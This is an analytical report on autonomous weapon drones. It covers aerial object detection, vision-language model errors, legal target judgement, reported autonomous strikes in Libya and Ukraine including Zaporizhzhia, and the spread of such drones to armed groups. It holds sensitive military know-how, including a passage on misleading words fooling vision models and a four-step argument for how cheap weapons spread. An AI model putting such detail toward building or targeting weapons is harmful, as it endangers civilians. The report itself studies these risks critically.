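People and vehicles take up few pixels in a drone's picture, and the view from above hides many of the features that models learn from ground-level photographs, such as a car's wheels. The detector in *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* scored 67 at heights of up to 120 metres and 50 above that. The cheap cameras on small attack drones may have trouble at much shorter range than expensive cameras. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV drone cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

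Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five detectors that search for whatever a user types, without extra training on overhead images. The best one made 21,408 correct detections and 47,058 false ones, so 69% of its detections were wrong, and it missed three-quarters of the objects. Tsourveloudis concludes that people could filter out the false alarms but that the detector is unsuitable for fully autonomous use. Another detector, in its most cautious configuration, was correct in 93% of its detections but found only 2% of the objects.

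The test was unusually hard. It included satellite images and 80 overlapping categories, so a detector could lose points for confusing an oil tanker with another cargo ship. It also counted low-confidence detections. The 69% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a weapon looking for one type of vehicle would be wrong. Still, it shows that a model's success with ordinary photographs is weak evidence of how it will perform from the air.

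More capable models do better. In *Drone-PUR*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general vision-language models multiple-choice questions about drone images. In more than 90% of cases, the relevant part covered less than 1% of the image.

| Task | Guessing | Best general model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a marked object and its features | 25% | 94% | 98% |
| Find the object that fits a description | 25% | 74% | 98% |
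| Infer an activity or situation | 20% | 79% | 97% |
| Judge directions and relative positions | 25% | 36% | 96% |

The best model almost matched people when someone had already marked the object. It did far worse than people when it had to find the right object among similar ones, which an autonomous weapon must do and terminal guidance does not. The questions were harder than a random sample because Wu and colleagues had discarded those that most small models could answer. But the multiple-choice format helped the models. When one of the largest had to locate the described object without a list of options, its success rate fell from 74% to 54%. The newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, were not among the 22 tested and might have scored higher.

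### False descriptions and misleading words

A vision-language model can hallucinate, meaning that it describes things that are not in the picture, and its description can be fluent and definite even when the image barely supports it. Basak, De and Desarkar (2026), in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, explain that aerial pictures make the problem worse because the objects are small and ambiguous and appear from unusual angles. They trained a small model to mark unsupported words and had another model rewrite the description, which cut by 61% the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture. That still leaves about two-fifths of the original error rate, and a drone would have to run the extra models on its limited onboard computer.

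A vision model can do worse with a partly hidden image than with no image. Wu and colleagues covered the parts of images that were needed to answer questions about a scene. With four such parts covered in pairs of ordinary and thermal images, one of the best models scored about 5 percentage points lower than it did with no picture. They suggest that what was still visible may have misled it. Trees, smoke and roofs hide parts of real scenes in much the same way, and a weapon that always has to give an answer will choose something even when the parts it needs to see are hidden.

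Written words can also mislead these models, because their training ties pictures to text. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 vision-language models on photographs of everyday objects next to a handwritten note bearing an unrelated word. The note lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Large models were generally less affected. GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, lost less than 3 points, while a model with 4 billion parameters lost 39. This matters for drones, which can carry only small models. However, the photographs were close-ups, and most writing is too small to read from the air. The risk would be greatest at low altitude in towns, where shop signs and lettering on vans put unrelated words next to people and vehicles.

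### Recognising an object and judging its legal status

Even if the software identifies what it sees correctly, the weapon can still pick the wrong target by attacking someone whom the law protects. A camera may show a person with a rifle, but that person could be a soldier, a police officer, a hunter or a farmer guarding animals. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Someone lying still in a field may be wounded, asleep, dead or waiting in ambush.

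The wrong target can also be an object. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures how language models behave in simulated military decisions. It counts strikes on purely civilian places, such as hospitals and residential areas, separately from strikes on infrastructure with both civilian and military functions, such as railways and power plants. Strikes on such infrastructure can be lawful, but they require a careful assessment of proportionality and precautions.

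Many argue that general models narrow this gap between recognition and judgement, and some evidence supports this. Unlike a conventional detector, a vision-language model can at least be asked whether someone is surrendering. The best model that Wu and colleagues tested chose the right account of a situation from five options in 79% of cases. Within one family of models, the score rose from 60% for the smallest to 71% for the largest, so further progress is likely.

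The models were much worse at some of the details that such judgements depend on. It can matter a great deal whether a person is approaching or fleeing, but no general model was right about pedestrians' directions more than 40% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. One of the largest models gave the opposite direction for 57% of vehicles heading towards the top of the picture.

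Special training improves a model's recognition of objects more than its judgement of situations. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on their drone images, and its accuracy at naming marked objects rose from 78% to 95%, while its accuracy at inferring situations rose only from 67% to 70%. If weapon makers use the same method to get a model small and fast enough for a drone, it may recognise rifles very well but still be poor at recognising surrender.

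A more basic difficulty is that the video may not contain the information needed to interpret a situation correctly. The situation questions asked which explanation the visible evidence supported best, but there may be no visible evidence that a man took a rifle from a body to keep it away from children, or that the people on a road are leaving under an agreed ceasefire. A human pilot watching the same video would also lack this information, but could ask the unit on the ground or wait for news. A general model, unlike a conventional detector, could use some of this background if it received it in writing before launch. That would help with facts known in advance, but a weapon without a radio link could not learn that a ceasefire began after take-off.

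### Would a machine make fewer mistakes than a soldier?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they should be compared with real soldiers, who are often frightened, exhausted or angry. Software has none of these weaknesses. A drone also doesn't need to protect itself, so in principle it could hold fire where a soldier would shoot first. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) says the greatest advantage claimed for these weapons is better targeting and precision, which might save both combatants and civilians. But it argues that software can deliver this only if potential targets can be reduced to categories. The case for autonomous weapons is therefore much stronger when the targets are warships and radars than when they are people.

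People also make mistakes when interpreting drone images. In *MM-UAVBench*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked people multiple-choice questions about real drone footage. On average, 80% of the answers were correct, but on the two counting tasks only 42% and 29% were. Pollanen points out that the base-rate formula applies to human judgement in general. A soldier who recognised 95% of fighters and mistook 2% of civilians for fighters would choose wrongly as often as the software in the example.

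Even so, people did far better than any general model in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, scoring above 95% on all four tasks in the table. The people could enlarge the image and were not under fire, so the result does not show how well a tired soldier would do. The software did not face battlefield conditions either. A fair test would give both the same combat footage and the same time to decide, which neither benchmark did. The claim that machines would err less could be true for some tasks, such as recognising a type of tank in clear daylight. But the published results suggest that machines would err more when choosing individual people in a mixed crowd.

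A pilot can also review the software's flags before an attack. If the pilot in the first example confirms 95% of the correct flags and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, about 18 fighters and 2 others remain, so 90% of the attacks would be on fighters. Software alone would need a false-flag rate about one-ninth as high to do as well. The pilot's check helps this much because people and software tend to make different mistakes.

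The check works only if the pilot does not simply agree with the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Both groups identified aircraft and then received advice from an AI. In the easier rounds, where they could verify the answer by eye, the cadets changed their answers to follow wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Training probably explains part of that difference, though people who choose a military academy may differ in other ways. About 45% of each group showed the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, or reluctance to accept an algorithm's advice. A human reviewer can therefore reject some of the machine's correct decisions as well as its wrong ones.

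Drones that carry the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes in similar conditions. If the model mistakes a camera for a weapon, they may all repeat the error many times before anyone notices. A frightened soldier may make that mistake too, but the soldier in the next position may not.

### Who is restrained by errors?

A state that obeys humanitarian law cannot use a weapon that picks the wrong target half the time in places where civilians are present. The state can test the weapon in many kinds of weather and terrain, confine it to places with few civilians, limit it to objects such as tanks, or keep a person involved in the decision to attack. Each measure costs money or reduces the military advantage. Proposed rules would also require foreseeing what an attack will do, which is hard when the error rate depends on who happens to be in view.

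An attacker who does not care about civilian deaths can skip all of this. For such an attacker, a mistake matters only if the drone misses its intended target, and a second drone may cost just a few hundred dollars. If the attacker wants to kill civilians, everyone in the crowd is a target, so the base rate in the calculation at the start of this section becomes 100% and the drone cannot choose the wrong person. Recognising a person is also much easier than telling a fighter from a farmer.

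Errors still restrain ruthless attackers in some ways. A weapon may strike the side that launched it if it misidentifies uniforms, or hit nothing of value if it misclassifies what is in a scene. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The base rate is lowest for an assassin looking for one particular person. With one target among 1,000 people, and the error rates of the first example, about 95% of the flags would be wrong. That makes the weapon unreliable for assassination, though the deaths of bystanders might not deter its user.

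After a strike, it can be hard to tell whether the software mistook the target for something else or the attackers meant it to hit such places. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reports that a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and that analysis of the wreckage showed it had chosen the target itself. That finding alone does not show which explanation is correct.

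## Have drones already chosen and attacked targets without a human decision?

Drones have probably chosen and attacked targets without a human decision, but the evidence is weaker than many headlines suggest. The best-documented case is a Russian attack in July 2026 that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian investigators, the drones had no antennas, so no operator could have approved the final choice of target. But people had already chosen the petrol station that the drones flew towards. The evidence for claims about Libya in 2020 is weaker. In Ukraine, most of the AI that both armies use in large numbers only steers a drone to a target that a pilot has picked.

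An attack has three steps: finding possible targets, selecting one, and striking it. Most disputes are about selection, the step that leaves the least evidence.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim comes from a 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government launched an offensive, with Turkish support, against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

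The Panel's text doesn't establish that machines hunted people on their own, although several news outlets in mid-2021 took it to mean that this might have happened for the first time. The word "or" leaves open which kind of weapon struck any particular convoy, and the sentence about programming describes the weapons' capabilities rather than their use in a given attack. The passage gives no date, place or victim for an autonomous strike.

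One misreading made the case look stronger than it was. An article from The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reported that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons. In the Panel's text, the casualties are Pantsir air-defence systems, not people.

The experts in that article disagreed about what had probably happened. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the Panel had heavily implied that machine learning chose the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that a Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had been. The fighting also involved missiles and howitzers, which made it harder to link any death to one weapon. The drone's maker, STM, had advertised onboard machine learning that could respond to vehicles and people. After the UN report appeared,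 STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). STM had reason to promote the drone's capabilities to buyers and, after the report, to protect its own reputation.

Weapons that select their own targets had been used before the unproven case in Libya. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar whose signal it detects. The Kargu-2 would have been new in choosing its targets by camera. Kallenborn pointed out that children do not carry powerful radars, so a weapon like the Harpy would not target them, but image recognition might mistake a child for a soldier.

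### Ukraine: software that finishes the attack

The most detailed account of the Ukrainian side is CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. It describes terminal guidance in use at the front. A pilot flies the drone towards the enemy, sees a truck on the video feed and flips a switch. One program then tracks the truck from image to image while another flies the drone, and both keep working if the video link fails. The pilot finds and chooses the target before the software takes over the attack.

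Some Ukrainian systems also automate part of the search for targets. Their software marks people, cars or armoured vehicles in the video, and the pilot decides which to attack. According to CSIS, the distance at which such software can recognise and lock onto a target has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre on average in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. Two months later, however, a Ukrainian manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Differences in cameras might explain the discrepancy, or CSIS's sources may have been describing their better equipment.

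CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones an army needs for each hit falls from nearly seven to about 1.3. This roughly agrees with CSIS's estimate that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine.

These figures are rough. CSIS also writes that the software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% would make it 3.5 to 8 times more likely. A strike counts as a hit if the drone lands within what operators consider a reasonable distance, so a hit may disable a tank without destroying it.

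The figures also rest on interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who want to sell the technology. CSIS does not describe a trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without it. Pilot skill matters a great deal, since the best pilots hit 30–50% of their targets under manual control. If units gave the new drones to those pilots, or used them mainly against large vehicles in the open, some of the difference in hit rates would be due to the pilots or the targets rather than the software.

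The Institute for the Study of War's assessment is less favourable. In May 2025, the manufacturer who had complained about the cameras told a reporter that the technology was still "raw" and did not work especially well on small front-line drones. Meanwhile, both armies had turned to drones that a pilot controls through an optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect. They would have had less reason to switch if terminal guidance had reliably produced hit rates of 70–80%.

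In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features. It built nearly 2 million drones that year, so the order amounted to about one in 200. (In another passage, CSIS describes the 2 million as drones that Ukraine had contracted for.)

Ukrainian officials often use "autonomous" for anything without a crew, and Ukrainian law does not define the term, so a claim of autonomy may mean only that the vehicle had no crew. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, but people steered all of them remotely. The long-range Lyutyi drone can follow parts of its route by itself, but a person mostly controls the final approach. CSIS concluded that humans still made the decisions to attack and that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield.

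One Ukrainian manufacturer, Aero Center, has since claimed an exception. According to Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test* (2026), the company's head told reporters in June 2026 about a single test in 2024. Ten quadcopters flew in a "Terminator" mode that searched for and attacked targets without human control in the final phase. Later reconnaissance found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and a wrecked truck. If this is true, the drones did all three steps two years before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. But the claim comes from the manufacturer and appeared long after the test, and nobody saw the drones choose their targets because they sent back no live video.

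### The V2U

In May 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist better known as "Flash", drew attention to a new Russian drone called the V2U. It is a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead of about 3 kg. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports his estimate that Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day and training the drone's AI in the process.

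In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War reported that the same drone detects, classifies and selects targets by itself and needs no operator to approve the strike. Yet it concluded in the same paper that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not arrived. That conclusion was about scale, since an army can field an autonomous weapon long before such weapons change how it fights. Fifty launches a day would come to 1,500 a month, while Ukraine alone built an average of about 250,000 drones a month in 2025.

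Bondar (2026), a senior fellow at CSIS, concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. A CSIS study 13 months earlier had found no such weapon on the battlefield, but it was mainly about Ukraine's own systems, and new wreckage had turned up since.

The wreckage is the main evidence. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile-phone network. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* cites Beskrestnov's count of at least three such drones. Once one of them was out of sight, nobody could have approved or cancelled its attack.

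Bondar also relies on the drones' behaviour in one reported incident, in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and attacked together. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones selected the target themselves and even decided as a group. But the incident took place in May 2025, and the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so a human operator could have seen the gathering and redirected the drones. The idea that V2Us coordinate by recognising the markings on each other's wings is also an inference, as Bondar acknowledges.

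According to Bondar, Russia has kept developing and using the V2U despite civilian casualties. Beskrestnov has also spoken of a drone that attacked a crowd at a market. These reports help in judging the danger, but they are weak evidence of autonomy because a human pilot could also attack a market.

Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* (2026) reports that Beskrestnov photographed a V2U with a new radio modem in February 2026. This complicates the account of a drone that gradually lost its radio link. Modems of this type relay signals between drones and let an operator control a drone in real time. Russia may be flying several versions, or it may have found that drones without a link hit too many wrong targets or send back too little information. The modem does not show that a person chooses the targets, since an operator might use it only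 to watch.

Much of this evidence comes through Beskrestnov. He is the source for Long War Journal's estimate and for the reports in Mezha and Militarnyi, and Bondar's report also links to his posts. Articles that repeat his findings do not independently confirm them. He has handled the wreckage and knows the subject, but he has also advised Ukraine's defence minister and later its president.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

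A drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times with help from Ukrainian officials and drone experts, and other outlets summarised the findings.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian model that resembles a large model aeroplane. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the Ukrainian investigators' reasons for believing it was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six drones, which had cameras but no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. The onboard computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images that helped the drone stay on course and the code that showed which kinds of objects it was trained to attack.

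They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to that petrol station and that the software was supposed to pick the exact target on arrival. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the software had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached a tank, because it failed to get round a building next to the station, hit a wall and exploded. The three people died because the drone navigated badly, not because the software mistook something for a target. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the wall or called off the attack.

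Whether the drone was autonomous depends partly on whether its target was the petrol station, which people chose, or the propane tank, which software chose. If the target was the station, the software only decided where to hit it, which is close to terminal guidance, whereas if it was the tank, the software had to select the target itself. The UN expert group's test is what a system is capable of doing. By that test the drone was probably autonomous, because software that attacks any propane tank it recognises could do so elsewhere. On this occasion, though, its users had given it a much narrower choice than they would have by ordering it to search a city for fuel tanks.

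According to The Insider, Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Bondar's April report had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include the injured, and those earlier incidents were less well documented. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) likewise reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both statements cover only Russian attacks, so neither contradicts the Ukrainian manufacturer's claim about 2024.

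Officials showed reporters two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the onboard computers inside them. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, so readers depend on what Ukrainian officials say they found.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Each type of evidence supports only part of the claim that a drone selected its own target.

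| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No modem or antenna in the wreckage | No operator could approve or stop the attack at the end | Whether the drone chose a target or flew to a fixed point |
| No radio signals during the flight | The drone was not sending video to a pilot | Whether it could receive commands |
| Code that lists types of target | The software could recognise and attack those objects | Whether it did so on that flight |
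| Drones that circle and then attack | Something changed their course after launch | Whether software or a person changed it |
| A modem on some drones | A person could have watched or intervened | Whether anyone did |

The evidence that a drone attacked without a human decision is strong when investigators find target-selection code on it and it has no means of communication. Ukrainian investigators report that the drones from Zaporizhzhia fit this description, which makes the evidence there much stronger than in Libya. A flight log showing which object the software detected and when the drone turned towards it would be better still. Such a log may exist, because some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. An examination by experts from a country outside the war would also help, as would testimony from Russian engineers or operators.

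Video can sometimes cast doubt on a claim of autonomy. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero said its Lancet drone had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, and some took this as a sign of growing autonomy, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the manoeuvres in the footage looked like a human pilot's. Manufacturers' plans are even weaker evidence. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no verifiable evidence that it had ever fielded one.

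### Both armies in autumn 2026

By early September 2026, Russia seemed to be ahead in using autonomous drones, though nobody outside its armed forces knew by how much. Ukraine said Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov reports that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv the same month. He also says Russia is using AI-equipped Molniyas, its cheapest drones, along the entire front.

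That could refer to terminal guidance or to software that selects a target. According to Bondar, every mass-produced Molniya already has simple terminal guidance. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025 alone, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. The drones in Zaporizhzhia also had target-selection software, but none of these accounts gives the number of Molniyas that have it. Meduza, summarizing the evidence in August 2026, reported that only terminal guidance had come into large-scale use. Beskrestnov may be describing a newer development, or he may be counting both kinds of software as AI.

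The software for selecting targets could spread quickly if it works, because Russia already makes the aircraft in large numbers. The basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, and volunteers designed it in small workshops before the state paid for mass production. A military that had to develop a special aircraft for an autonomous weapon would need much longer.

According to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those attacks had been reported by late August. In May 2025, Fedorov announced a larger drone that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find and strike targets by itself, but the Institute for the Study of War judged that it was unclear how autonomous the drone really was. Beskrestnov says Ukraine began using AI to search for targets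 before Russia did, mainly in reconnaissance images, but has only prototypes of AI-driven attack drones. As a government adviser, he may have an interest in warning that Ukraine is behind. Fedorov had promoted the technology in office, which gave him an incentive to present Ukraine's progress favourably.

### What kind of models do these drones use?

The software in these weapons is mostly small and specialised. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small collections of images so the models can run on cheap onboard computers. A team at Ukraine's defence ministry found that several specialised models analysed drone footage more accurately than one large model. The ministry has built a big collection of labelled combat images, and vetted companies can train their software on the images that resemble what their drones will see. The companies have to retrain the software often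 because both armies keep changing their decoys and camouflage.

The Russian systems appear to be similar. The V2U reportedly uses a small trained detector, and each combat flight can provide new images for training. Ordinary terminal guidance on the Molniya is simpler. According to Bondar, it follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without recognising the object.

None of these accounts reports a vision-language model choosing targets aboard a drone. Bondar writes that Russia adapts open-weight language models from Western and Chinese developers for government and military use, but describes the AI on the drones as a set of narrow functions. Beskrestnov says an operator can tell the newer drones to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse they see, and show them what a warehouse looks like. This sounds more general, but a small detector or a program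 that compares images could follow that instruction too.

Drones in combat can apparently finish an attack without a link to a human, but the evidence so far does not show that they need a general vision model to do it. Ukrainian engineers do, however, build on open-source image-recognition tools to save time and money.

Anyone examining an unencrypted onboard computer would probably notice a vision-language model, because even a small one usually takes up a gigabyte or more, while a small detector may need only a few megabytes. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the files, and they described a list of object types that the software had been trained to attack.

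## Who could obtain such weapons?

Small states could obtain autonomous drones most easily, because they can buy them from larger states or pay companies to develop them. Some armed groups already attack with drones dozens of times a year. These groups could probably add simple targeting software, but no public evidence shows that any has let software choose a target. A lone attacker can download the same software, but would struggle to get explosives and test the weapon.

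### The argument that the weapons will spread

The argument that autonomous weapons will reach almost anyone who wants them has four steps:

1. Shops and manufacturers sell suitable drones all over the world.
2. Anyone can download software that recognises targets.
3. Using the two together takes little skill.
4. One person can launch as many of the weapons as they can afford, because none of them needs a pilot.

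The best-known advocate of this argument is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his June 2023 evidence to the British House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023), he put most weight on the fourth step. An armed group with 20 pilots can fly about 20 piloted drones at a time, however many it owns. Without that limit, Russell said, a small group could launch tens of thousands of weapons, or conceivably millions, which could kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb but would spread like small arms. About 100 million AK-47 rifles are already in non-government hands.

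Russell thought such weapons might eventually cost as little as a landmine, about £6. A million of them would then cost £6 million, which a rich criminal organisation could pay. At the current price of a Ukrainian FPV drone, a million would cost $300 million to $400 million, which many states but very few other buyers could afford.

He also criticised what he calls the "sole ownership fallacy", the assumption that only one's own armed forces and their allies will have the new weapons. Biologists once made a similar argument against the American biological weapons programme, warning that successful research would produce cheap weapons of mass destruction that weaker enemies could use against the United States.

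### Drones and software

Until recently, armed drones were so expensive that almost no one but states had them, but insurgents can now buy commercial models for under $1,000, according to BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups*. In Myanmar, drones were rare before the 2021 military coup. ACLED, which tracks political violence, now ranks the country third in the world for recorded drone events, behind Ukraine and Russia. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread among Myanmar's armed groups to commercial components, freely available knowledge, networks for sharing it and improvised workshops.

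Heavy sanctions have not cut off Russia's supply of electronics. Bondar examined data on 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and other uncrewed systems, and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. Most were ordinary commercial products. A small state not under sanctions should have less difficulty buying them.

Software is at least as easy to find. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group behind the US policy on autonomous weapons, told Michigan Public (2018) that he had found the necessary tools online for free in about three minutes. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, and general vision models let users describe a target in words instead of collecting pictures of it.

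Two hobby projects brought the danger to wider attention. In March 2024 an entrepreneur posted a video of a small drone that chased people by itself, and warned that terrorists could adapt the idea. In January 2025 OpenAI cut off access for an engineer whose videos showed a motorised rifle responding to commands spoken to ChatGPT. These short demonstrations do not show how often such software would pick the wrong target, or whether it would work in poor light or at a distance.

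Downloading a model is only the start of the work. Few armed groups have anything like the labelled combat images that Ukrainian companies use for training, though they would need such images less if they were willing to attack any vehicle or person.

### How much skill do the weapons require?

FPV drones are hard to fly because the pilot has to control tilt, rotation and power by hand, sometimes with a signal delay of two to three seconds. Terminal guidance takes over the last and often most difficult part of the flight. CSIS found that Ukrainian soldiers can learn to use drones with such autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to one day, whereas training used to require extensive flight hours.

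This finding supports the third step of the argument, but only for people who receive finished drones. The soldiers don't write the software, fit it to the drone or find out why it fails in fog. They also belong to an army that supplies instructors, spare drones and information about where to fly. An armed group that received finished drones from a state could benefit from the same short training, while one that built its own would still need engineers.

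Learning to fight with drones also takes much longer than learning to use one feature. Project Archangel, a Russian volunteer organisation, has trained thousands of people in about 20 cities. Its courses typically last two to three months and cover practical flying, defence against enemy drones and the use of new equipment. Bondar concludes that battlefield results depend on training as well as hardware.

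The best evidence about armed groups comes from Mali. Niccola Milnes, a specialist in uncrewed aircraft, told a conference that an attack with FPV drones in Sévaré in April 2026 must have taken at least a year to prepare, according to Le Point's *Conflits au Sahel* (2026). Milnes also said the groups are seriously short of equipment. They lack flight simulators, their batteries fail in the heat, and every drone they lose in training or combat is hard to replace.

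Autonomy would reduce the need for trained pilots, but it would not solve the shortage of drones. A group with few drones to spare for pilot practice would also have few to spare for testing software.

### How armed groups use drones now

Armed groups have adopted piloted drones quickly. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* counts 469 non-state armed groups, including insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, that used drones in at least one attack in the five years to 2025. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025.

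Islamic State was one of the first groups to convert civilian drones into weapons on a large scale. It did so in Iraq and Syria, especially during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Its affiliates in Africa have used fewer. The Nigeria-based Islamic State West Africa Province deployed armed drones ten times between 2024 and early 2026, according to an ACLED count reported in Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* Another affiliate attacked the airport in Niger's capital on 29 January 2026. According to some reports, it delivered explosives by drone, which would have been its first such attack in the country, but others mentioned only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades (Serwat, 2026, *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*).

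The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM is much more active. OODA Loop's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* reports that ACLED recorded at least 69 JNIM drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali between 2023 and early 2026. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) gives a higher figure of more than 100 cases across the Sahel in three years, perhaps because it includes incidents other than strikes. The Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in northern Mali, carried out another 28 attacks in 2024 and 2025. According to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, these two groups carried out more than half of the nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in Africa in 2025, a total almost three times that of 2024.

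The attacks have also become more ambitious. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) describes how African armed groups moved from using drones for surveillance to using them as weapons. In 2026 JNIM and the separatists used FPV drones in a joint assault on Mali's army and its Russian allies. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis et al., 2026) describes videos in which one drone dives at a Russian military vehicle and another narrowly misses a jet on an airfield. On 28 September, fighters ambushed their targets near the town of Niono, striking first with drones and then attacking on the ground. At least four Russians died, according to *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026).

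In Mexico, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel has a dedicated unit that uses drones to watch and attack rival gangs. Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025) cites Mexican media reports that the authorities dismantle up to eight explosive drones a day in the state of Michoacán. In Colombia, ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 61 and 333, according to The Guardian.

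The Houthis in Yemen have had more advanced weapons than any of these groups because Iran has supported them. They were the first to use the Iranian-developed Shahed drone, against Saudi Arabia in 2019, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. In September that year, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities and halved the country's oil output. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. ADF Magazine reports that the Houthis are now helping al-Shabaab and Islamic State in Somalia to develop their own drones.

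None of these accounts describes a non-state actor's drone that selected its own target. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* says the drones in the Saudi attack were probably not fully autonomous. Corey-Boulet and colleagues write that the drone in the Malian video "locks on" to its target, but that may only mean that the pilot aimed it well. Videos filmed from attacking drones generally suggest a human pilot, because a drone that sends back live pictures still has a link to its operator.

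The absence of known cases is only moderate evidence that none exist. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators identified target-selection software because they recovered working computers and could read the code. Few drone attacks in the Sahel or rural Mexico receive that kind of examination.

### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, a company presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill people with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers soon obtain the drones and murder politicians and student activists. Campaigners showed the film at that month's CCW meeting in Geneva, and it had more than two million views within weeks. Russell says at the end of the film that the technologies already exist and only need to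 be combined and made smaller.

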